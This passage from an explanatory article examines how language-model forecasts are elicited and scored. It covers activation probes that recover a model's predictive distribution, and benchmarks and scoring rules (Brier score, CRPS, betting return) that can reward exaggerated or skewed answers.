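Repeated sampling is slow, so newer work tries to avoid it. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers and sampled 100 predictions of the next number in each. They then trained small networks, called probes, to estimate the mean, the median and the greedy answer from the model's internal activity just before it began to generate its answer. They also trained probes to estimate seven quantiles, using the quantile loss with the model's own samples as the outcomes.

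The probes worked well. For numbers between −1 and 1, the average squared error was 0.006 for both the mean and the median, and 0.015 for the greedy answer. The quantile probes also tracked how widely the model's predictions varied. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy answer is harder to recover because it is a by-product of writing numbers digit by digit. This explanation fits the 2030 example above.

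A probe could in principle give a user any summary from a single run, regardless of which number the model would have written. But it recovers the distribution of the model's answers, which may be badly calibrated. The probes were also less reliable on kinds of data they hadn't seen in training. Piskorz and colleagues studied predictions of the next number in a sequence, which a model doesn't need to reason at length to make.

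### What the benchmarks reward

ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, two well-known benchmarks for AI forecasters, use questions about future events, which models answer with probabilities. Yang and colleagues, who built Prophet Arena, say ForecastBench mainly uses the Brier score. Prophet Arena reports the Brier score, the calibration error and the return from betting on each forecast in a prediction market. Models rank differently on these measures. In results up to October 2025, GPT-5 had the best Brier score of five highlighted models, while Claude Sonnet 4 came third on the Brier score but had the lowest calibration error.

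The Brier score rewards reporting the mean, but the betting return does not reward a precise probability. Prophet Arena bets $1 on "yes" if the model's probability is at or above the market price and on "no" otherwise. If the price is 60 cents, reports of 61% and 99% earn the same return, so the return does not discourage exaggeration. It is useful for measuring whether a model's forecasts contain information that the market price doesn't reflect.

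Accuracy is an even worse measure of a model's probabilities. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem in the training experiments. In Bereket and Leskovec's toy test, the well-calibrated model and the one that always said 1% or 99% were both right 75% of the time. Ye and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between training with and without the division, although the probabilities were clearly worse with it.

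Some benchmarks reward different summaries for different questions. According to *LEAP* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting unrelated to the expert panel of the same name, the FutureX benchmark scores a single choice from a list as right or wrong, which rewards the mode. For numbers, it uses a score based on squared distance. Because this score runs only from 0 to 1, it must penalize very distant misses less than squared error would. FutureX then averages the scores across question types into one figure.

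*LEAP* scores numerical forecasts with the CRPS, divided by the size of the true value and capped at 1. The CRPS is proper, but dividing it this way makes it improper because, like percentage error, it favors forecasts that are too low. In the lognormal example, ignoring the cap, the best curve to report would have a median of about 2.1 years instead of 5.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, lists average absolute error, root mean squared error and two relative measures as common choices for scoring point forecasts. If a model's beliefs are skewed, no single number can be the best forecast under all of these measures. The CRPS doesn't solve this problem for a model that gives only one number, because it then reduces to absolute error, as *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026) notes. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting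 Evaluation* (2026) runs each such model ten times and treats the answers as samples from a distribution.

A leaderboard can also reward gambling, as contests with a single prize do, especially when questions depend on each other. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2023 test with questions about US politics in 2025, with the presidential election a toss-up. If the election settles every question, a model that honestly forecasts 50% on each gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that answers as if one candidate is certain to win scores either 0 or 1, so it has an even chance of coming first.

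### Has anyone asked for a skewed date?

None of these studies tests whether changing the scoring rule changes the date a model gives for an uncertain milestone, and there may be no published study that does. The closest work concerns other right-skewed quantities. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares language models on simulated worlds and real data. The models gave five quantiles for each uncertain quantity.

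Whether more capable models forecast better depended on the scoring rule. On yes-or-no questions about the simulated worlds, they did better, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and forecasting skill across 27 models. On matching questions about quantities, scored by the CRPS, they did worse at long horizons, with a correlation of −0.42. The change of question didn't cause this reversal, because more capable models did better again when the researchers turned the quantile forecasts into probabilities of passing a single threshold and scored them with the Brier score.

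A test with one threshold checks a forecast at only one point, while the CRPS scores the whole distribution. The more capable models had their largest losses in the upper tail, where a test with a single threshold may barely detect the error. AI timelines have the same kind of tail, so a model could do well on "will the milestone arrive within ten years?" and still give poor probabilities for later dates.

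That study changes how researchers grade a forecast after the model has made it. It doesn't test whether a model would report a different number if it were told the scoring rule. Researchers could test this by adapting the urn experiments. They would give a model the lognormal distribution, announce a penalty or name a summary, and see whether its answer moves between the mode (1.84 years), the median (5 years) and the mean (8.24 years). They could then repeat the test with a real milestone, for which the model has to form the distribution itself. Until someone runs these tests, a date from a chatbot is hard to interpret unless the user has named the summary they want.
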